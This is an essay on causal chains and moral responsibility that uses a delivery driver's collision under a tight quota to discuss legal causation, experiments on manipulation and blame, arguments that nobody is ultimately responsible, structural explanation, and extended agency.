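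The principle doesn't bind every court or fit every offence. In *MacAngus and Kane v HM Advocate* (2009), Scottish judges held that an adult's deliberate decision to take a drug doesn't necessarily break the chain from the supplier. The House of Lords had taken a broader view of causation in *Empress Car* (1998), where a company kept diesel in a tank next to a river and an unknown person opened the tap. The Lords found the company guilty of causing the pollution. They reasoned that to decide what caused it, a court must consider why the law imposes the duty. Parliament wanted companies to guard against such interference, so a stranger's act was no excuse unless it was out of the ordinary. In *Kennedy*, the Lords confined this reasoning to offences like this one.

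The driver's late braking is unlikely to break the chain back to the employer under Hart and Honoré's principle. The driver chose to carry on, but didn't intend to hit anyone and thought "I can make it", so the choice wasn't informed. Nobody intended the harm in the breeze example either, whereas the man with the petrol did. If the driver had seen the cyclist and swerved to hit them out of spite, the chain would almost certainly end with the driver. An unbroken chain doesn't by itself make the quota-setter guilty of anything, since a prosecutor or claimant would also have to prove whatever fault the law requires.

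### How people judge causal chains

Hart and Honoré claim that people using common sense trace harms back to deliberate acts and stop there. Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, tested whether people prefer voluntary causes to physical ones. When every link was physical, participants tended to choose a recent cause. When an earlier link was a human action, they tended to trace the outcome back to it. For example, if a van's brakes failed because a hose burst, people might name the burst hose as the cause, but if somebody had cut the hose, they would probably name that person. Participants' judgements of how sufficient each cause was for the outcome partly explained this preference. The results support the first part of Hart and Honoré's claim, that people trace harms back to deliberate acts.

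The second half holds less well when one person sets out to make another act. In *Manipulating morality*, a set of studies from 2015, Phillips and Shaw gave 78 people a story about workers who raid a village for food and kill some of its inhabitants. The government has caused a food shortage, either deliberately, so that the workers will attack, or by accident. The workers know nothing of the government's intentions, so their situation is the same in both versions. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' agreement that the workers deserved blame averaged 5.32 when the shortage was accidental and 4.35 when it was deliberate, a moderate effect of about 0.62 standard deviations.

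Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would be the same in both versions, since the raid depends on the shortage and on the workers in the same way. The participants were therefore responding to something the measure leaves out.

One explanation is that people have a fixed amount of blame to hand out, so blaming the government more means blaming the workers less. Phillips and Shaw tested this with 334 new participants. This time the government always plotted an attack on a particular village, and the workers attacked either that village or a different one. The workers received less blame when they attacked the intended village (3.89 against 4.27), although the government received about the same blame in both versions. The effect was small (0.22 standard deviations), but it is hard to explain if the amount of blame is fixed.

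In further studies, participants who agreed more strongly that the government (or its counterpart in other stories) had made the others act tended to blame those others less. Participants' views of how wrongly the government or its counterpart had acted didn't explain the difference in blame. In a study of 300 people, a deliberate plan raised agreement that the plotter had "made" the others act from 3.51 to 5.27, but didn't change how much participants thought the situation had caused the action. Phillips and Shaw conclude that intentions change judgements of causation, which then change judgements of blame. That order seems plausible, but they changed only the plotter's intentions and measured both judgements afterwards, so the data can't establish that one judgement produced the other.

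A bad intention earlier in a chain doesn't always reduce the blame given to someone later in it. Phillips and Shaw describe an earlier study by David Lagnado and Shelley Channon that used a scenario in which a wife gives her husband an overdose, an ambulance centre ignores her call, and he dies. Participants didn't blame the centre less when the overdose was deliberate. Phillips and Shaw point out that the wife meant her husband to die but didn't mean the centre to ignore the call. The later person's blame seems to depend on whether the earlier person intended them to act in a certain way.

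*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven online experiments, with 480 participants each, that tested the parts of manipulation separately. In one of the six stories used, a tourist on a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman want to kill someone, and he knocks over a table so that it kills a man. In the comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded. Participants answered questions about causation, free will, moral responsibility and blame, and their answers were averaged into a responsibility rating from 1 to 7. The businessman's average rating was 3.52 in the drug story and 5.74 in the pigeon story.

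The other experiments changed one feature at a time.

| What changed about the first agent | Effect on the second agent's rating |
|---|---|
| Was a human instead of an animal or object | No significant difference |
| Acted on purpose | No significant difference |
| Foresaw the second agent's action | No significant difference |
| Intended the second agent's action | Fell from 4.93 to 4.53 |
| Also intended the death | Fell from 5.44 to 4.87, if the second agent intended it too |
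| Bypassed the second agent's reasoning, as the drug did | Fell from 5.42 to 3.63, if the second agent intended the death |

In several experiments, the reverse also happened: the businessman's intentions lowered the tourist's rating, although the businessman had no influence on what the tourist did. Part of the reduction may therefore come simply from having two people with overlapping aims in the chain. The effect on the manipulated person was clearly larger than the effect in the other direction only in the experiments with bypassing. Murray and Lombrozo suggest that people consider how easily the outcome could have failed to happen. A tourist who is determined to kill Cedric would adjust the plan if conditions were slightly different, so the death depends more securely on the tourist and less on the businessman. Philosophers use similar stories to argue about whether anyone is responsible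 in a deterministic world, but these experiments show only how people respond to the stories.

People hold someone partly responsible for carrying out another person's decision. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) suggests that this is because the person carrying it out knows the goal and directly causes the result. This explanation only loosely fits a driver following a dispatcher's instructions, because nobody told the driver to hit a cyclist.

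If these findings extend to the collision, most people would probably think the quota reduces the driver's responsibility only a little. The quota-setter wanted parcels to arrive on time and may have wanted drivers to hurry, but didn't want a collision. The quota also affected the driver's actions through the driver's own reasoning about whether there was time to cross. An employer who set the quota to make drivers take risks at crossings would be more like the government in Phillips and Shaw's story, and participants would probably blame the driver less, even if the driver had seen the same quota.

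## Tracing an action back to upbringing and society

Whoever set the quota had reasons, and those reasons had causes too. The driver's readiness to take small risks also had causes, perhaps a hurried family or an earlier job. Some philosophers argue that if we trace these causes back far enough, nothing is left for the driver to be responsible for. Others reply that a choice can have causes outside a person and still be that person's own. Social theorists ask instead why drivers in that job have collisions at all.

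### Shrinking the person

People usually excuse others for what they couldn't control. Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, applies this rule consistently and finds that it excuses almost everything. He describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If no child runs into the road, he has only a little carelessness to regret. If a child does and dies, he blames himself for a death, although his carelessness is the same and he had no control over the child. Nagel speaks of "moral luck" when we judge people for something that depends partly on factors beyond their control. He finds four kinds, and the delivery driver has all of them:

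- luck in results, because a cyclist happened to be on the crossing;
- luck in circumstances, because this employer had a tight quota;
- luck in character, because nobody picks an impatient temperament;
- luck in causes, because earlier events led to the choice to carry on.

If we subtract everything outside an agent's control, including upbringing and society, the area of genuine agency shrinks to what Nagel calls an "extensionless point". Limiting responsibility to a pure act of will doesn't help, because even a coughing fit can interfere with a decision, as Nagel notes, citing Feinberg.

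Nagel thinks we can't stop seeing people as doers, so he doesn't conclude that nobody is to blame. He considers refusing to subtract the factors outside a person's control when we judge what they did. On this view, the driver who carried on and hit someone is responsible for that, whatever made it possible. Nagel's only objection is that this answer doesn't explain why subtracting those factors seemed right.

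In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett diagnoses the problem by remarking that if you make yourself really small, you can externalise virtually everything. Nagel's subtraction treats the driver's impatience as something that acts on the driver rather than as part of the driver. Once habits, values and reasons have been treated the same way, what remains is too small to control anything. But we don't have to draw the agent's boundary there. We could count the driver's weighing of the quota against the risk, and the values behind it, as the driver's own activity.

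This is a good reply to anyone who treats a person's character as an outside influence. It doesn't answer the objection that, however much we count as part of a person, that person has a history they didn't choose.

### Strawson's regress

The philosopher Galen Strawson develops that objection in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994). In his sense, we are "truly" responsible only if it would at least make sense to call it just to reward some of us with eternal bliss in heaven and punish others with eternal torment in hell. His argument, slightly condensed, is as follows.

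1. When people act for a reason, what they do depends on how they are mentally, including what they value.
2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for how they are, at least in some mental respects.
3. To be truly responsible for that, they must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded.
4. They could make such a choice only if they already had some principles of choice, such as preferences or ideals.
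5. They must be truly responsible for those principles too, so they must have chosen them, using still earlier principles.
6. This would require them to complete an infinite series of choices, which is impossible.
7. So nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Suppose the driver decided last year, after a warning, to put punctuality first. That decision reflected a fear of losing the job, and the driver would need to have chosen that fear too. We soon reach heredity and early childhood. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but he points out that whether they try and how well they succeed depend on what they were already like.

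Chance doesn't stop the regress. The philosopher Robert Kane holds that people partly make themselves when they struggle between duty and desire and nothing determines the outcome in advance. Strawson asks why someone whose undetermined effort turns out well isn't merely lucky. His conclusion is therefore the same whether or not the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later (determinism).

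Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, reject step 2. They think it is enough that the driver acted without threats, compulsions and the like. Strawson answers that this is a weaker sort of responsibility than the one most people believe in. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that some parts of ordinary belief support the demand for self-creation while others contradict it. One of Nagel's examples fits this view, since people condemn the envious for envy that they never chose and may never act on.

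The regress seems to rule out the kind of responsibility that could make someone deserve heaven or hell. But a court that bans the driver for a year, or an employer that insists on retraining, claims much less about the driver's responsibility.

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom targets a less extreme idea. The *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* says that a person deserves blame "basically" if they deserve it just because they knowingly did wrong, not because blaming them would do some good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility*, all sceptics about responsibility deny that anyone meets the requirements for deserving blame in this sense.

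Pereboom's argument uses several cases in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. The cases differ only in the origin of Plum's reasoning. In each one, he meets the conditions for moral responsibility that leading compatibilists have proposed. He endorses the desire that moves him and could resist it, he would have acted differently given certain other reasons, and he sometimes restrains himself on moral grounds.

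| Case | Where Plum's selfish reasoning comes from |
|---|---|
| Direct control | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to reason |
| Programming | Neuroscientists created him and programmed him to be often, but not always, selfish |
| Strict upbringing | His home and community trained him when he was too young to prevent it |
| Ordinary determinism | He had a normal childhood in a world where determinism is true |

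Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible when others control him directly. If no difference between neighbouring cases affects his responsibility, Plum isn't responsible under ordinary determinism either. Pereboom says the best explanation is that in every case, factors beyond Plum's control determined what he did.

**From direct control to programming.** In an early version of the argument, the neuroscientists controlled Plum from moment to moment, and critics replied that this left no agent to excuse. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom therefore has them press a button once. He compares its effect to that of a disgusting smell, which can make people judge others more harshly without stopping them from being agents. He also uses numbers to show that Plum could resist his selfishness. The button produces 15 units of it, just enough for him to kill White.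 If Plum had recently had a better pay rise than he expected, the killing would have taken 16 units, and he would have let White live.

John Martin Fischer thinks that Plum could be responsible if he was programmed but not if he is under direct control. He and his co-author Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible only if they own the mechanism that produces their actions. Roughly, they come to own it by seeing themselves as agents whose choices affect the world, and as fair targets for praise and blame. A mechanism that somebody else operates with a button doesn't seem to be Plum's. Pereboom replies that if one press of a button cancels ownership, any passing influence does too, and people would lose responsibility several times a day.

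A smell is a better comparison for the button than bad news is, because it also affects people without giving them a reason, whereas people can think about bad news before they act. Fischer could reply that a smell only influences a decision, while the button determines it. But if determinism is true, a smell can also be the factor that decides what someone does. Someone who wouldn't excuse Plum because of a smell will therefore find it hard to excuse him because of the button.

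Buckareff resists it in another way in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, arguing that under direct control Plum doesn't exercise intentional agency at all, because the causal process runs through other agents in the wrong way. Plum is then like Davidson's climber, who doesn't let go intentionally. Buckareff's account has to allow for intentional action under ordinary influence, since a dispatcher's phone call also makes the driver's action depend on somebody else.

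Pereboom regards training through a strict upbringing as a less strange kind of programming. Real children argue with their parents and compare them with other parents, so they have some part in how they turn out. Pereboom excludes this by stipulating that the training of Plum, the agent in his example, came too early for him to change it. This makes Plum's upbringing match the programming case, but it also makes his childhood unlike most.

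**From strict upbringing to ordinary determinism.** Children can now argue back, but if determinism is true, earlier causes settle how they argue and whether they succeed. A more important change is that nobody set out to make Plum selfish. Some compatibilists think this change is decisive, and experiments on manipulated agents have shown that it affects how much people blame someone. Pereboom replied in *Living without Free Will* (2001) by replacing the scientists with a machine that forms by chance and has the same effects. Many people would still excuse Plum, but perhaps because the machine interferes with how he normally decides. Ordinary determinism involves no such interference, so this step looks weaker than the other two.

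Michael McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, advises compatibilists not to rely on differences of this kind, because an opponent can usually revise the story to remove them. He accepts the steps but takes them in reverse, starting with ordinary determinism. There, Plum can feel guilt, pride and resentment like anybody else, and neither side may assume an answer to the disputed question of whether he is responsible. If the steps hold, that question is equally open when Plum is directly controlled. McKenna claims only that it isn't clear that the manipulated Plum lacks responsibility. He is therefore willing to accept that a manipulated person can be responsible, which many people find hard to believe.

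Pereboom admits that his argument can't force a compatibilist to agree. If neighbouring cases are alike, we could extend our certainty about the button case to ordinary life, or our uncertainty about ordinary life to the button case. We need an independent reason to trust our judgement about one of them, and the four cases don't provide it.

### Upbringing and the ability to recognise reasons

In "Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility" (1987), Susan Wolf asks what an upbringing can damage. Her example is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up at his father's side, admires him and comes to share his values. As an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim, and on reflection he is entirely content with the desires that lead him to do so.

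Wolf doubts that JoJo is responsible, because his childhood left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. She argues that nobody creates themselves, but most people can recognise reasons, notice their faults and correct some of them, and she thinks this is enough for responsibility. If so, Strawson's step 2 requires too much, and how an upbringing shaped someone matters more than the fact that it did. Unlike JoJo, Pereboom's Plum sometimes restrains himself for moral reasons.

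The delivery driver is presumably like Plum in this respect. A childhood spent hurrying might explain the driver's impatience, but it wouldn't stop an adult from understanding that a cyclist's safety matters more than delivering a parcel on time.

Wolf relies on readers agreeing that JoJo isn't responsible. David Faraci and David Shoemaker put versions of the story to members of the public in 2010, and reported that the answers didn't support her. It is also hard to tell in practice whether someone can't recognise a reason or just doesn't care about it.

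### Sapolsky and Mitchell

In *Determined* (2023), the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky makes a biological case against free will. He traces an action back from the neurons active a second earlier to hormones, adolescence, childhood, the womb, genes and culture. He imagines a student at a graduation ceremony and a person collecting the rubbish afterwards. He argues that if the two had swapped everything in their lives that they couldn't control, they would have swapped places.

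In *Undetermined*, Mitchell (2025) replies that nobody disputes these influences. Most of the evidence for them is statistical, and it doesn't show that together they leave only one possible action. Mitchell points out that Sapolsky seems to accept that physics is indeterministic at the smallest scale. Sapolsky must therefore hold that a person's beliefs, desires and other mental states determine every choice despite this indeterminism, and Mitchell finds no evidence that they do.

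Mitchell compares making a choice to passing sentence in court. A country's constitution, laws and precedents don't produce the right sentence automatically, so a judge has to decide how much each consideration matters in the case at hand. Similarly, a brain can't store weights in advance for every factor in every situation it might meet. People have to work out the weights as they go, and Mitchell says this work is the person deciding. People can also think about their own motives and train themselves over the years, for example in self-control.

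The comparison shows that people do more than look up stored answers, but not that more than one answer was possible. A chess program can evaluate positions no one has played and still choose the same move every time it starts from the same position and settings. Mitchell relies on noise in the brain to leave more than one outcome possible, but a system made of noisy parts can still behave reliably, as he and Potter think brains do.

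He also accuses Sapolsky of circular reasoning. On his reading, Sapolsky says that we have no control now because we never had any before. Strawson's heredity argument avoids the circle by starting with a baby, who has no control over anything, and adding that control can't come from a past without it. That second premise is doubtful, because babies who can't speak grow into adults who can, without ever choosing to have a language. The ability to weigh reasons could develop just as gradually.

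Much of the disagreement is about what free will is supposed to justify. Mitchell wants to show that people can act for their own reasons, and he may be right. Sapolsky's main concern is whether anyone deserves to suffer for what they did, and the ability to act for reasons doesn't settle that by itself.

### Why this driver, and why drivers in this job

All these arguments are about what one person deserves, but an employer that wants fewer collisions needs to know something else. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel explains the difference in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) by retelling a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied, "That's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why he robbed instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks and not something else.

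Garfinkel also imagines a teacher who decides before an exam to give exactly one A. Mary gets it because she wrote the best paper. The quality of her paper explains why she got the A and her classmates didn't, but not why only one student got an A. If Mary had written a bad paper, somebody else would have got the A.

The same is true at the depot. Suppose that it has 100 drivers, half of them impatient. Under the present quota, an impatient driver has a 14% chance of a collision each year and a patient one 6%, so the depot can expect 7 + 3 = 10 collisions. (To keep things simple, no driver has more than one a year.) The manager dismisses those ten drivers and hires ten others, half of them impatient. The depot now has 48 impatient drivers and 52 patient ones, and can expect

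48 × 0.14 + 52 × 0.06 = 9.84 collisions.

The depot has about ten collisions a year, and replacing every driver who hit someone has made almost no difference. An easier quota that halved everyone's risk would reduce that to about five. The quota helps to explain the depot's total, while impatience helps to explain why this driver had a collision when a colleague didn't. But impatience can also affect the total. If the manager could identify patient drivers and hire only those, the depot would have six collisions a year under the existing quota.

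Sally Haslanger, in "What Is a (Social) Structural Explanation?" (2016), describes how people's position in society can explain what they do. Lisa and Larry are equally talented, treat each other as equals and have a baby. They can't afford childcare, and women where they live earn less than men. Lisa quits her job because they would lose more money if Larry quit his. The wage gap and the price of childcare limit what a couple in their position can sensibly do, so we can explain her decision without supposing that she lacks ambition or that Larry is prejudiced.

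A quota can work this way too. In the driver's original decision table, carrying on was the better act only if the chance of a cyclist was below 1 in 1,000. Suppose the delay from braking would also lose the driver a bonus worth 9 units of utility, in addition to the 1 unit already lost by braking. Carrying on is then better whenever the chance is below 1 in 100. The driver's values and character have not changed, and anyone else in that seat with the same priorities would face the same table.

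The driver still played a part. They would have braked in time with an easier quota, but also with more caution under the existing one, so finding a structural cause is no reason to dismiss a personal one. However, a structure can reduce blame if people would lose a great deal by acting well, so a driver who would lose their home has a stronger excuse than one who would lose a bonus.

### Responsibility without guilt

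If the quota explains the collision rate, someone ought to change it, even if setting it wasn't a crime. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed her social connection model for problems like this. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she tells the story of Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy can't find another she can afford within reach of her work, and then can't raise the deposit for the one she settles on. The landlords and agents she deals with follow the accepted rules, but she still faces homelessness because of what many people do for ordinary reasons.

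The usual way of assigning responsibility, which Young calls the liability model, is to identify who did wrong in the past and separate them from everybody else. Young keeps this model for cases where someone did wrong. In her own model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to help change it. This responsibility is forward-looking and doesn't imply guilt, and people can meet it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise.

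Both models can apply to the same collision. A court could find the driver negligent, while managers, regulators, drivers' unions and customers who expect next-day delivery share the task of changing how depots set quotas. Young's model applies only if the quota is part of an injustice, such as drivers having no other way to earn a living. It does not apply if the quota is just a mistake.

Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to the book, objects to separating responsibility from guilt so completely. If people have a duty to help change a structure this year and do nothing, then under Young's model they simply look forward again next year, and they never have to answer for having failed. Nussbaum's objection seems right. Young had a practical reason for avoiding blame, since people who feel accused tend to defend themselves instead of organising. That is a reason not to mention guilt too early,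 but it doesn't show that nobody is ever guilty of failing to act.

### Whether the van and the employer are part of the actor

Young treats the members of a structure as separate people who owe something to others. In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, the anthropologist F. Allan Hanson (2009) goes further and argues that the actor itself extends beyond the individual. Clark's extended mind included only a notebook that serves as memory. Under Hanson's theory of extended agency, if an action requires several people and things, all of them together are the agent that performs it. On this view, the driver and the van together hit the cyclist, possibly along with the software that planned the route and the employer that set the quota.

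Hanson concludes that moral responsibility also belongs to the whole. In his example, one man provokes a victim into chasing him into the street, and another runs the victim down with a car. Hanson argues that awareness and choice are not enough for responsibility, because the deed also has to happen. This one happened only because of the two men and the car together. He doesn't claim that the car, which has no awareness or choice, is responsible by itself.

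It doesn't follow that the car shares in the responsibility. Even if someone can't be responsible for a deed that never happened, the things that made the deed possible needn't be responsible too. Hanson supports his view with the example of a woman who rides a bicycle, drives a car and then becomes president, with the power to order a nuclear attack. Her responsibility grows enormously although she is the same person, and he thinks only extended agency explains this well. A simpler explanation is that she can now do far more harm and is aware that she can.

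The criterion also includes too much. The van's engine can't burn fuel without air, and the driver can't breathe without it, so air would be part of the agent that hit the cyclist. Hanson anticipates this in a footnote, where he excludes whatever contributes too little, such as the make of the car, and whatever is always present, such as gravity and oxygen.

But whether something is always present depends on which cases we compare. Oxygen isn't always present for a diver, while the van is present on every round the driver makes. We have good reason to leave something out of an explanation if it is always present, but that is a poor test of whether it is part of an agent. A worse problem is that Hanson's criterion makes the cyclist part of the agent that hit them, and so partly responsible, because the collision required the cyclist, whose contribution was neither small nor constant.

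Murakami (2023), in *Reconstructing Agency from Choice*, quotes a narrower criterion from the philosopher Nakayama. An extended agent is either a core agent together with a tool it uses to perform an action, or a group of agents acting jointly. This excludes the cyclist, whom the driver doesn't use for anything. It also excludes the air around the van but includes a diver's air tank, which seems sensible. The criterion includes the van, and also the employer if drivers and managers deliver parcels jointly. It excludes the quota unless the managers count as using it as a tool.

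This criterion works because it starts with an ordinary agent who uses things, but that agent is the individual Hanson hoped to replace. Murakami rejects the idea that every agent has such a core, because the parts of a system can depend on one another in circles, and prefers to define an agent as a series of choices. Without the core, though, we again need a way to exclude the air from the agent.

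Hanson's proposal is more attractive when nobody can separate the contributions of people and software. His example is Eurotransplant, a computerised system that ranks patients waiting for donated organs. If such a system learned from experience, he says, it could become impossible to tell which part of a decision came from the people and which from the program, and only the whole could be responsible. The same might be true of a depot where software keeps adjusting each driver's quota. However, the cyclist's family can't sue a combination of managers, software and vans the way they can sue the company, which has money, a legal identity and staff who can respond to a claim.
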